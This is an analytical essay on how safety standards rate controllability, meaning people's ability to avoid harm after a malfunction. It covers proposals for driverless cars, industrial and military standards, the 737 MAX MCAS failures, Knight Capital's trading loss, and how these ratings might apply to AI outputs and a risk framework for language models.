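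The remaining measure is how clearly the vehicle's motion reveals its intention. If an observer assigns probabilities to *n* possible manoeuvres, and *H* is the entropy (the uncertainty) of those probabilities, then

*clarity = 1 − H / log n*

Suppose a car might go straight on, turn or stop. If all three seem equally likely, clarity is 0. If the observer is 90% sure of one and considers the other two equally likely, it is about 0.64. This score can be high even if the observer is sure of the wrong manoeuvre, so the proposal adds a timing condition that uses the correct one:

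*time when the true intention becomes clear ≤ time when the person must commit − time the person needs to respond*

For example, a pedestrian reaches the kerb 4 seconds after a car comes into view and needs 1.5 seconds to judge its motion and stop walking. The pedestrian must therefore be able to tell within 2.5 seconds that the car will not yield. If this becomes clear only after 3 seconds, the pedestrian may step into the road before stopping. As with a driver, the condition compares the time available with the time needed, but here the person reacting is outside the vehicle.

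The worst of the four measures determines the predictability class. The proposal then combines the two ratings as follows:

*C = min(3, T + penalty)*

The penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2, and 2 for P3. For example, a vehicle with a reliable but reduced fallback (T1) that certain road users find hard to anticipate (P2) gets 1 + 1 = 2, or C2. The table lists every combination and the resulting ASIL for an event rated S3 and E4.

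| | P0 or P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | C0 (no ASIL) | C1 (ASIL B) | C2 (ASIL C) |
| T1 | C1 (ASIL B) | C2 (ASIL C) | C3 (ASIL D) |
| T2 | C2 (ASIL C) | C3 (ASIL D) | C3 (ASIL D) |
| T3 | C3 (ASIL D) | C3 (ASIL D) | C3 (ASIL D) |

### How well the proposal holds up

Shinde and colleagues offer the rule only as an illustration. They also suggest taking the worse of the two ratings, or having experts fill in a table for each kind of scenario. Taking the worse rating changes 4 of the 16 combinations. For instance, a vehicle with a T0 fallback and P3 behaviour would be C3 instead of C2. At S3 and E4, the choice between these two equally provisional rules would therefore determine whether the result is ASIL C or ASIL D.

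The classes also have no calibrated thresholds. A T1 fallback "usually" meets its deadline, but the proposal gives no figure comparable to the 99% for C1. Until the new classes have such figures, readers cannot assume that T1 is equivalent to C1.

Transferability should be easier to measure than controllability by drivers, because a machine, unlike a driver, does not become wary after its first fault. Showing with 95% confidence that a fallback works more than 99.9% of the time takes 2,995 trials without a failure, which is feasible with simulated faults but not with human volunteers. But the trials must be independent, and running the same software through the same scene 2,995 times may reveal little more than running it once. Testing ten types of fault in ten sets of road conditions would take almost 300,000 trials if developers wanted that confidence for each combination. Shinde and colleagues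 accept that testing alone cannot support the strongest claims.

They also warn against using the predictability measures both to train the driving software and to prove it is safe. The software could learn to score well without becoming easier for people to anticipate.

A more basic weakness of predictability is that the proposal ties it to the setting and the kind of observer, rather than to a type of fault as it does for each transferability rating. Pedestrians might find a working car very easy to predict and still not know that its brakes have just failed. A useful test would have to show observers how the vehicle behaves during the fault.

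Under the rule, other road users' ability to avoid harm also counts for less than ISO's definition allows, because good predictability never improves the rating set by the fallback. A slow delivery robot with no fallback would be rated C3 even if almost everyone could step out of its way.

The greatest difficulty is that the purpose of the combined rating is unclear. Shinde and colleagues write that it does not replace the standard's controllability class or relax the ASIL. Yet they also enter it in the ASIL table as evidence for choosing that class, and note that good ratings go with lower ASILs. If a team follows the table literally, an S3 and E4 event with T0 and P0 goes from ASIL D to no ASIL. The fallback would then be a reason to engineer that same fallback less rigorously, like the monitor in the runaway car. If the rating cannot lower the ASIL, it records useful evidence, but the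 team still has to choose the official class some other way.

### Whether a fallback should count as controllability

The argument for counting a fallback toward controllability is that it does what the driver used to do, with a limited time to prevent harm and some probability of succeeding. Counting it would also help the suppliers that Shah and Ibarra describe, because their parts could keep their old ratings if the automation compensated as reliably as a driver. Some engineers already use "controllability" this way. *Data Driven Quantitative Evaluation of Safety Controllability for Automated Vehicle* (2025) defines "safety controllability" as the ability to keep the vehicle safe when faults occur.

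ISO's definition does not support this, because a fallback inside the system under analysis is neither a person involved nor an external measure. The timing does not fit either, because a fallback that takes over within the FTTI prevents the hazardous event that people would have to react to.

A driver is also largely independent of the car's electronics and can still see and think if a power supply fails. An automated fallback may share a power supply, sensors or a software mistake with the main system. When engineers divide an ASIL D requirement between redundant parts, they have to show that the parts do not fail together, but a controllability rating includes no such check.

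For these reasons, a fallback is better treated as a safety measure. Shinde and colleagues prohibit counting it twice unless its availability is part of the item's definition and the team can justify relying on it in that event. The item's boundary therefore matters. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* treats the item as the whole vehicle and its supporting infrastructure, so every fallback is part of the item.

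A supplier analysing only a brake booster could draw the boundary more narrowly and treat the automation as an external measure. The vehicle's maker would then have to turn that assumption into a written requirement for the automation, with its own ASIL. This would deal with the hidden duties that Koopman, Kane and Black describe, and could spare some suppliers a higher ASIL without changing the definition of controllability.

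Even a fallback that works on time can cause harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging them underneath. Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a lane, so a rating based only on speed and stopping place would have scored pulling over higher than staying put, even though it made the injury worse.

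Stopping can also put people elsewhere at risk. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. In some, vehicles had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely. Nobody has shown that these incidents injured anyone, but a stopped robotaxi can delay an ambulance whose patient is far from the scene and cannot react.

### The ISO revision and the new UN rules

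The next edition of ISO 26262 could settle some of this, but it is late. In January 2024, UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027. A July summary from the consultancy Omnex, *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), gives the second quarter of 2028, which is also later than HORIBA MIRA's slides suggested. It lists a second draft for the end of 2026 and a draft for international ballot a year later.

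Omnex lists gaps that the committees still need to address, including how to validate machine learning and how to handle handovers between car and driver. The list does not include a definition of controllability for cars without drivers. Teams have to work with the 2018 text until the new edition appears, so they will likely face the choice between C3 and a non-conforming method, which Shah and Ibarra describe, for at least another year.

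The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads, and must keep monitoring the vehicles after they go on sale. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they work for automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals.

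The rules consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 treaty, and a parallel global technical regulation. UN News expected them to take effect within about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date matches the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued for Regulation 185 on 30 July. The treaty's members have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

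This approach largely avoids having to rate controllability, because it is based on the driving system's performance instead of people's ability to compensate for its failures. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, includes a proposed clarification for features with no human fallback user. Under the proposal, when the vehicle leaves the conditions these features were designed for, they must still aim to stop it in a safe place and obey traffic rules.

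The definition of a sufficiently safe stop is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from September 2026 with open questions about how to define the stopped state, assess its risk and decide what the vehicle must do afterwards. The working group has begun planning a second phase of rules.

Japan has proposed a lamp to show when a vehicle is driving itself. In surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, about 70% of respondents wanted to be able to tell from outside a vehicle whether it was being driven automatically or manually. The lamp could help other people allow for the way automated cars tend to drive. It would not by itself show whether the car is about to stop, so it would cover only a small part of what Shinde and colleagues mean by predictability.

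### Whether remote operators can react in time

Many driverless vehicles can call on a person in a control centre, but whether that person could react in time depends on their job. A British analysis from October 2026, included in the GlobalAutoRegs documents, sorts remote support into four kinds.

| Kind of remote support | What the remote person does | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | Disables automated features until someone lifts the order | Nobody remotely |
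| Fleet management | Observes the vehicles | The automated system |
| Assistance | Provides information | The automated system |
| Driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The remote person |

Remote assistance mostly gets stuck vehicles moving again. *Automated vehicle safety reforms*, from Australia's National Transport Commission, gives the example of an assistant who plots a route around an obstacle or confirms one that the vehicle has suggested. If the vehicle is waiting safely, this help can take a minute without endangering anyone. But if the brakes fail or a child runs into the road, the vehicle has to respond before the assistant has understood the picture on the screen.

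According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the UN rules refer to remote functions 19 times but define only remote termination. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes explaining "remote intervention" as support with tactical decisions while the automated system continues to do all the driving. On that reading, the rules give an analyst no reason to assume that a remote assistant will react in time. The British analysis also suggests possible new requirements for how a vehicle should behave when it does not get the remote support it expects.

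DGITM (2024), a document from the French transport ministry, explains that French rules require anyone who intervenes remotely to have authorisation and a driving licence for that type of vehicle. A licence is evidence that someone can drive, but not of how soon they would notice a fault while watching a screen.

Remote driving is the only kind of support in which a person's reactions could prevent a crash directly, as they do in an ordinary car. The remote driver has the same time available but needs longer to respond, because the video and the commands are delayed. If these delays add 0.3 seconds in total, a car at 50 km/h travels another 4 metres before it responds. If the person must first take over from the automation, and needs the 2.7 seconds that was average in experiments inside cars, the total is 3 seconds, in which the car travels about 42 metres. A remote driver also can't feel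 the car start to turn, one of the cues for the fast steering reflex.

The remote connection can also fail for many vehicles at once. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a mass stranding that the company attributed to a mobile network overloaded during a concert, although the concert was not on the street where the vehicles stopped. An earthquake or a power cut could have the same effect on a larger scale, when the vehicles most needed help. To count a remote driver towards controllability, an analyst would therefore need evidence about the network, the number of vehicles each person handles, and how quickly people react.

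## How aircraft, machinery, military software and trading rely on human reaction

Other fields also demand less of a safety system when people could probably avoid the harm themselves, but the size of this allowance varies greatly. One way to compare allowances is to ask how often people must succeed for the risk to stay the same. If the allowance lets a system fail *k* times as often, the share of people who avoid the harm must be at least

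*1 − 1/k*

For one controllability class in the car industry, where *k* is about ten, that share is 90%.

### Avoiding the hazard in process plants and on machines

IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 is derived from, applies to equipment such as the emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants. One of its methods is a risk graph, a branching diagram with four parameters: how bad the consequences would be, how often people are in the danger area, whether they could avoid the hazard, and how often the dangerous event would happen without protection. Most paths through the diagram end at a Safety Integrity Level (SIL) from 1 to 4, where 4 is the strictest.

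The avoidance parameter has only two classes, "possible under certain conditions" and "almost impossible". The analyst chooses between them by considering whether skilled people supervise the process, how quickly the danger develops, how easily they would recognise it and whether they could escape. Choosing "possible" usually lowers the required SIL by one. For systems that act only when needed, Lohn gives failure rates of about one in ten uses at SIL 1, one in 100 at SIL 2, one in 1,000 at SIL 3 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4. A one-class change in avoidance therefore affects the safety requirement about as much as a one-class change in controllability.

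IEC 61511, the version for the process industry, suggests conditions for claiming the allowance. An alarm must alert operators that the protection has failed, and they must have an independent way to shut the plant down or get everyone out. They must also have more than an hour to do so, or a time that is definitely long enough. A reviewer can check these conditions much more easily than an estimate that 90% of people would cope.

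ISO 13849, the standard for control systems on machinery, has a similar parameter. It sets a required performance level from a (least strict) to e (strictest), and each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last column of the table compares the upper limits of those ranges.

| Injury | Time in the danger zone | Avoidance possible (P1) | Avoidance scarcely possible (P2) | Increase in permitted failure rate |
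|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or short | a | b | 10 times |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c | About 3 times |
| Serious | Seldom or short | c | d | 3 times |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e | 10 times |

Changing the avoidance class always moves the result by one level, but the levels are unevenly spaced. People have to succeed about 90% of the time in the first and last rows, and about 70% in the middle two. Designers should choose P1 only if there is a realistic chance of avoiding the accident or greatly reducing its effects, so partial success counts, unlike in ISO 26262.

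Machine designers can also make it easier for a person to react in time. While someone inside the safety fence is teaching an industrial robot its movements, the standard for robots limits its speed to 250 millimetres per second so that the person can step away or stop it. The person also holds a three-position switch, and the robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position. A startled person may let go or squeeze harder, and either reaction stops the robot.

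When people would be too slow, the machine has to react to them. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, stops the machine when someone breaks a beam. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger as

*distance = approach speed × time for the machine to stop + allowance for reaching through*

At the standard's walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a machine that takes half a second to stop needs a safety distance of 0.8 metres plus the allowance. The person doesn't have to notice anything, and engineers can measure the stopping time.

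### Software control categories in military systems

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* normally combines the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, it replaces probability with a software control category, because past data cannot show how likely a particular software function is to fail. The category depends on how much control the software has and whether anyone or anything else could intervene. Severity and control category together give a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

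| Control category | What the software does | Index if someone could die | Index for critical severity, one step lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no planned way to detect a problem and intervene | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 |
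| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | 2 | 3 |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but needs no operator action to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor provides safety information | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can skip the design analysis too. Index 4 requires only safety tests.

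If a failure could kill someone, having time to intervene does not reduce the required work, because categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1. The work decreases only at category 3, where a command has no effect until someone or something completes it. An operator who falls asleep at a category 2 display may allow the accident, but falling asleep at a category 3 system blocks the command.

One of the notes on category 2 also appears to reverse the timing condition. It assumes that the time available to the operator "does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response, which would leave the operator with no margin or too little time. The drafters presumably meant the opposite. *AC 450.141-1* (2020), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on software for space launches, repeats the sentence.

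That guidance also offers a different classification, based on whether an operator could readily recognise wrong information as wrong. This matters because an operator with plenty of time still won't intervene if the display looks normal.

Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, doubts that semi-autonomous software is necessarily safer than autonomous software, because aircraft crews have lost track of what shared automation was doing. Van Eikema Hommes also questions the car industry's ratings. On a tight motorway exit, for example, adaptive cruise control radar may miss the car ahead, and the crash could be fatal (S3). With an exposure of E2 and a controllability of C0 or C1, this hazard is still rated QM, but it's unclear what evidence supports the controllability rating. Where good data are missing, Van Eikema Hommes considers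 severity alone the most conservative basis for a rating.

The categories above come from the original 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 amendment as the current version, so a project that follows the standard should check the tables in that version. The amendment is part of revision E, which the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement for a military test centre, still cited in May 2026.

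Some developers want to combine the military and automotive approaches. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car standard because the military one defines few specific measures for each level of risk. A team that does this has to account for the fact that a driver's quick reaction can lower the ASIL of a potentially fatal fault by two levels, while an operator's quick reaction may not change the military index.

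### What Boeing expected of 737 MAX pilots

Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's software guidance, the required software level depends only on how severe a failure would be. Human reaction can still affect that level, because manufacturers can rate severity on the assumption that the crew will respond correctly, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack and the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up. Pilots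 could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To end the cycle, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.

Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. In giving this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the fault, correct it with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

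The assumed reaction time came from guidance for test flights. Test pilots often allow one second to recognise a fault and three more before reacting, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities. Manufacturers appear to have turned this into a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees in that time.

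The panel found no studies supporting these times. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. FAA studies of private pilots found that some took many seconds, or even minutes, to recognise and respond to a fault. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even for events they expected.

The steps between severity levels are also much larger in aviation than in other fields. Lohn gives approximate limits of one failure per 100,000 hours for the software level corresponding to "major", one per 10 million for "hazardous" and one per billion for "catastrophic". The table shows what each allowance would require of people if it alone had to keep the risk constant.

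| Allowance | Increase in permitted failure rate | Share of people who must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery, one avoidance class | 3 to 10 times | About 70% to 90% |
| Process plant, one avoidance class | About 10 times | 90% |
| Car, from C3 to C2 | About 10 times | 90% |
| Aircraft, from hazardous to major | About 100 times | 99% |
| Aircraft, from catastrophic to major | About 10,000 times | 99.99% |

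If slow pilots would lose the aircraft, a "major" rating was therefore justified only if almost no crew was slow.

### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing had evidence that some pilots would react slowly. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator session in which one test pilot, with help from a colleague, dealt with the moving stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic. An engineer then asked whether Boeing should raise the rating, since some pilots might not react quickly enough. Boeing cited the slow result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but apparently nobody told the FAA.

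Two pilots are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the slow response should have prompted a larger test. The session also took place before March 2016, when Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser further.

A more basic flaw in the tests behind the rating was that Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser directly, without simulating the faults that could cause the movement. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose drop. One such fault, a false angle-of-attack reading, would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates to warn of a stall, and produce warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The tests therefore measured how pilots responded to a single clear problem, while a real crew would have to find that problem among several alarms.

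Accounts differ on how far the simulated stabiliser moved. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had experienced the stabiliser moving as far as MCAS could command. But the Indonesian investigators' final report, as quoted by AirInsight, found that the tests never reached the 2.5-degree limit. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) adds that engineers considered only three seconds of movement, or 0.81 degrees. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different versions of the software.

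Sources also disagree about the 2016 redesign. The NTSB describes a new simulator evaluation that left the rating unchanged, while Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing did not re-run its safety assessments on the updated logic.

The Indonesian investigators also found that Boeing had not considered repeated activation. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS takes about nine seconds to move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees. If the crew reverses only 2 degrees each time, half a degree remains, and after five cycles the aircraft is as far out of trim as if they had ignored one full activation. In June 2016, a Boeing engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but didn't regard it as a safety issue. Participants in a review meeting two days later decided that false sensor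 readings did not require a redesign.

### How three crews responded

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew eventually turned off the motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned the motor off again. They landed safely. ThePrint reports that they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was happening and stop MCAS, 55 times the assumed four seconds.

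The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft and encountered the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots countered it each time but never used the cutout switches. According to SINTEF (2020), the captain handed control to the first officer about 54 seconds before the crash. The nose-up corrections then became shorter, and the force needed on the control column rose to 103 pounds (47 kilograms). All 189 people on board died.

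On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to reverse this with the trim switches roughly 12 seconds after it had started. After MCAS activated a second time, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The electric motor appears to have been on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

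Crews may have reacted sooner than these times suggest. According to the Indonesian report, as quoted by AirInsight, the Lion Air pilots first pulled on the control column, which made their slower use of the trim switches understandable. Pulling on the column didn't end the cycle, however. The Ethiopian crew used the switches that could end it, but by then switching off the motor wasn't enough to bring the aircraft back into trim.

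The NTSB issued seven recommendations to the FAA. Two concerned manufacturers that assume pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly. These manufacturers would have to consider every alert that could accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. One recommendation covered the MAX, and the other covered the remaining large US-certified transport aircraft. Three more asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop proven methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and then write those methods into its rules. The last two asked the FAA to develop standards for systems that show crews which action is most urgent, and then to require that these systems be installed.

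FAA (2022) lists the use of a single sensor, repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement among the safety issues it reviewed. The revised MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column alone. These changes leave the crew much less to do, so safety depends less on predicting how pilots will respond to several alarms at once, which is the harder problem the NTSB raised.

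### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In trading, the harm is usually financial, but an automated error can grow just as quickly. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares. The account below is based on the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against the company from October 2013.

While Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. In 2005, Knight had also moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and hadn't retested Power Peg afterwards.

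When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server started Power Peg and kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion in unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion in others. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

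Starting at 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 internal emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. The emails were a possible warning, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived. Staff had enough time to react before the market opened, but they didn't know about the fault.

One attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so Power Peg started there too. Knight had no written procedure for this kind of incident, and its staff had to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading.

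### Limits and kill functions in automated trading

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already covered this danger. It requires brokers to block orders before they reach the exchange if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, or appear to be mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. Knight had some controls, but they didn't stop the faulty server's orders, and its limit on one internal account didn't automatically block orders when it was exceeded. The company paid a $12 million penalty.

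European Union rules that took effect in 2018 are more detailed. Firms that use trading algorithms must have:

- pre-trade limits on price, order value, order volume and the number of messages
- a cap on how often a strategy can repeat, after which the system shuts off until a designated person restarts it
- real-time monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a relevant event
- a kill function that immediately cancels all of the firm's unfilled orders, on one exchange or on all of them.

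A kill function still depends on someone noticing the problem and deciding to use it. At Knight's average rate, an alert after five seconds would have come after more than 7,000 trades. Cancelling unfilled orders doesn't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought. Pre-trade limits don't need a person to react, but they work only if someone has set them tightly enough. The cap on repetition addresses a weakness that Knight's system and MCAS shared. Each action could look acceptable, but the system could repeat it without limit.

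Unlike an aircraft or vehicle crash, some trades can be cancelled afterwards. After Knight's failure, however, exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved especially far.

### Price swings faster than any trader can react

*Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), by Neil Johnson and colleagues, reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US share prices from 2006 to 2011. In each one, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, changing by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. For comparison, the researchers note that a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds just to realise that the king is in danger. They argue that markets behave differently on timescales shorter than about one second, where only machines can respond to one another.

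The speed of these events is well established, but their cause is less certain. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, attribute them mainly to market rules and to a type of order that can sweep through many prices on a single exchange. If they are right, one large order could cause a swing without any chain reaction between algorithms, though a human trader would still be too slow to react.

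A short automatic pause may help in larger crashes. On 6 May 2010, an important US share-index future fell about 5% in four and a half minutes, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds. The exchange's system then stopped trading in it for five seconds. According to the US regulators' joint report, selling pressure eased during the pause, and the price stabilised and began to recover when trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out why a market is falling, so the pause probably helped mainly by interrupting automated trading.

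US exchanges have since introduced price bands for individual shares. If a price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. Unlike the five-second pause, this gives people time to look for an error.

### Which assumptions anyone had tested

The best-supported assumptions in these fields are about quantities engineers can measure or limit, such as a machine's stopping time or a robot's speed. Boeing tested pilots without the alarms that would accompany a real sensor failure, and it took its four-second limit from instructions for test pilots. Knight relied on staff to notice and contain a failure but gave them no proper alert and no procedure to practise.

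After both failures, the most useful remedies limited how much the system could do before anyone reacted. The revised MCAS acts only once, with no more force than the pilot can counteract, and a trading system with a repetition cap stops when it reaches the cap and stays off until someone restarts it. People still make decisions, but a slow decision does much less harm. These limits are easiest to set when designers can measure the dangerous output, such as degrees of stabiliser movement or the dollar value of shares.

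## Applying controllability to AI decisions

Engineers rate controllability by assuming a malfunction has happened and estimating how many people would still avoid the harm. An analyst can assess an AI system the same way, by assuming it has produced a particular wrong output, such as an excessive drug dose or an unjustified refusal. The analyst then works out who could prevent the harm, what would alert them and how long they would have to act.

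In a car, the person who has to react is usually the driver. With an AI output, it could be the user who receives it, the organisation that operates the system, or the person it affects. Sometimes the user is also the person affected, as when someone asks a chatbot about their own medicine. When a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, they are different people, and the error can be missed because the clerk sees the income figure the software used but doesn't know it is wrong, while the applicant, who knows their own income, may never see the figure.

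### What differs from a car fault

ISO 26262 defines a hazard in terms of malfunctioning behaviour. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, consider this definition appropriate for road vehicles, where risk usually comes from faulty parts, but not directly suitable for AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a system containing AI can create risk even when every component behaves as intended. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adds that a system can do harm by meeting its specification. If a benefits office tells its software to refuse every claim with a missing document, the software will refuse people who qualify even when it works as specified. An analyst should therefore start from the harmful output, whatever caused it.

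A driver can feel a car pull to one side, but a language model's wrong answer can be worded as fluently and confidently as a right one. A person may therefore not notice the error, however much time they have. If an AI summary of a patient's record leaves out an allergy, a doctor who has a week to act on the summary has no more reason to doubt it at the end of the week than at the start.

The affected person may also never learn about the decision. If a filter rejects a job application, the applicant may assume that the company chose a better candidate. If nobody at the company reads the rejected applications, no one can react, even if the post stays open for months.

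One error can also repeat across thousands of cases, which multiplies the harm but can let the operator detect a problem that no single case would reveal. Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a week and normally refuses 20% of them. Weekly refusals then vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 13 (√(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8)). An error that wrongly refuses another 5% of claims adds 50 refusals a week, which staff who watch the total should notice in the first week. An error that affects 1% of claims adds only 10. The accumulated excess then takes more than 14 weeks to reach three standard deviations of the running total, and by then the office has wrongly refused 144 people.

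Some harm from AI decisions can be reversed afterward, unlike a collision. An office can pay a benefit late, and a company can restore deleted files. Whether such a correction counts as control depends on the harm the analyst has specified. Paying a benefit three months late prevents a permanent loss of money, but not an eviction in the second month.

### A risk framework for language models

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, February 2026) links these questions directly to ISO 26262. It presents a framework for organisations that use large language models in engineering work, such as writing requirements or preparing tests. The framework has four levels of autonomy, modelled on SAE's levels of driving automation.

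| Autonomy level | What the model does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Assisted | Supports the user's work within the context the user provides | Keeps full control of the result |
| 1. Guided | Proposes ideas or actions of its own | Reviews and approves each one |
| 2. Supervised | Carries out defined tasks independently | Monitors the work and intervenes when necessary |
| 3. Fully automated | Acts or decides without human confirmation | Uses the output without checking it |

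The framework also has three levels of impact. At low impact, a wrong output has minimal or reversible consequences. At medium impact, mistakes can spread into later work and affect its cost, quality or safety. At high impact, the model directly influences a system's design or behaviour, or handles sensitive data, and an error can have severe consequences.

A matrix combines autonomy and impact into four levels of risk. Minimal-risk uses need only ordinary quality management and a person to check that the output is plausible, much like the QM class in ISO 26262. High-risk uses need extensive validation, a fallback and a structured safety argument.

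Otten and colleagues work through two examples. The first is a tool that checks whether an engineer's requirements are clear and complete, and suggests better wording. The researchers rate the tool as guided because the engineer must approve every change. Combined with medium impact, this makes it low risk. The second is a system that tells people with little legal training whether a law applies to their situation. The researchers rate this system as fully automated with high impact, which makes it high risk.

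They then map the framework onto the car industry's ratings. Impact corresponds mainly to severity. Autonomy corresponds mainly to controllability, because autonomy indicates how far a person can intervene or correct the model. They suggest interpreting exposure as how often or how widely the model is used.

### Where the mapping fails

The link between impact and severity is the most convincing of the three. However, low impact includes reversible consequences, so an analyst could count the same remedy twice. For example, if a company can restore its files from a backup, the analyst might use this to justify both a low impact rating and a good controllability rating.

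Exposure fits less well. In ISO 26262, it depends on how often people are in a particular situation, not on how many cars the manufacturer sells. Suppose hospitals use a dosing tool 100,000 times a day, and 2% of those uses involve a drug whose dose depends on body weight. For an error in handling weight, exposure in the ISO 26262 sense depends on the 2%. The number of patients the error could reach, 2,000 a day, also depends on the total number of uses. Both the percentage and the total matter, but the risk matrix includes neither, so a tool with ten users gets the same risk level as one with a million.

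The link between autonomy and controllability is the weakest. Autonomy largely determines how much time the user has to react, but controllability also depends on how much time they need. If nothing happens until the user approves it, they can take as long as they like, but being asked for approval doesn't help them recognise an error.

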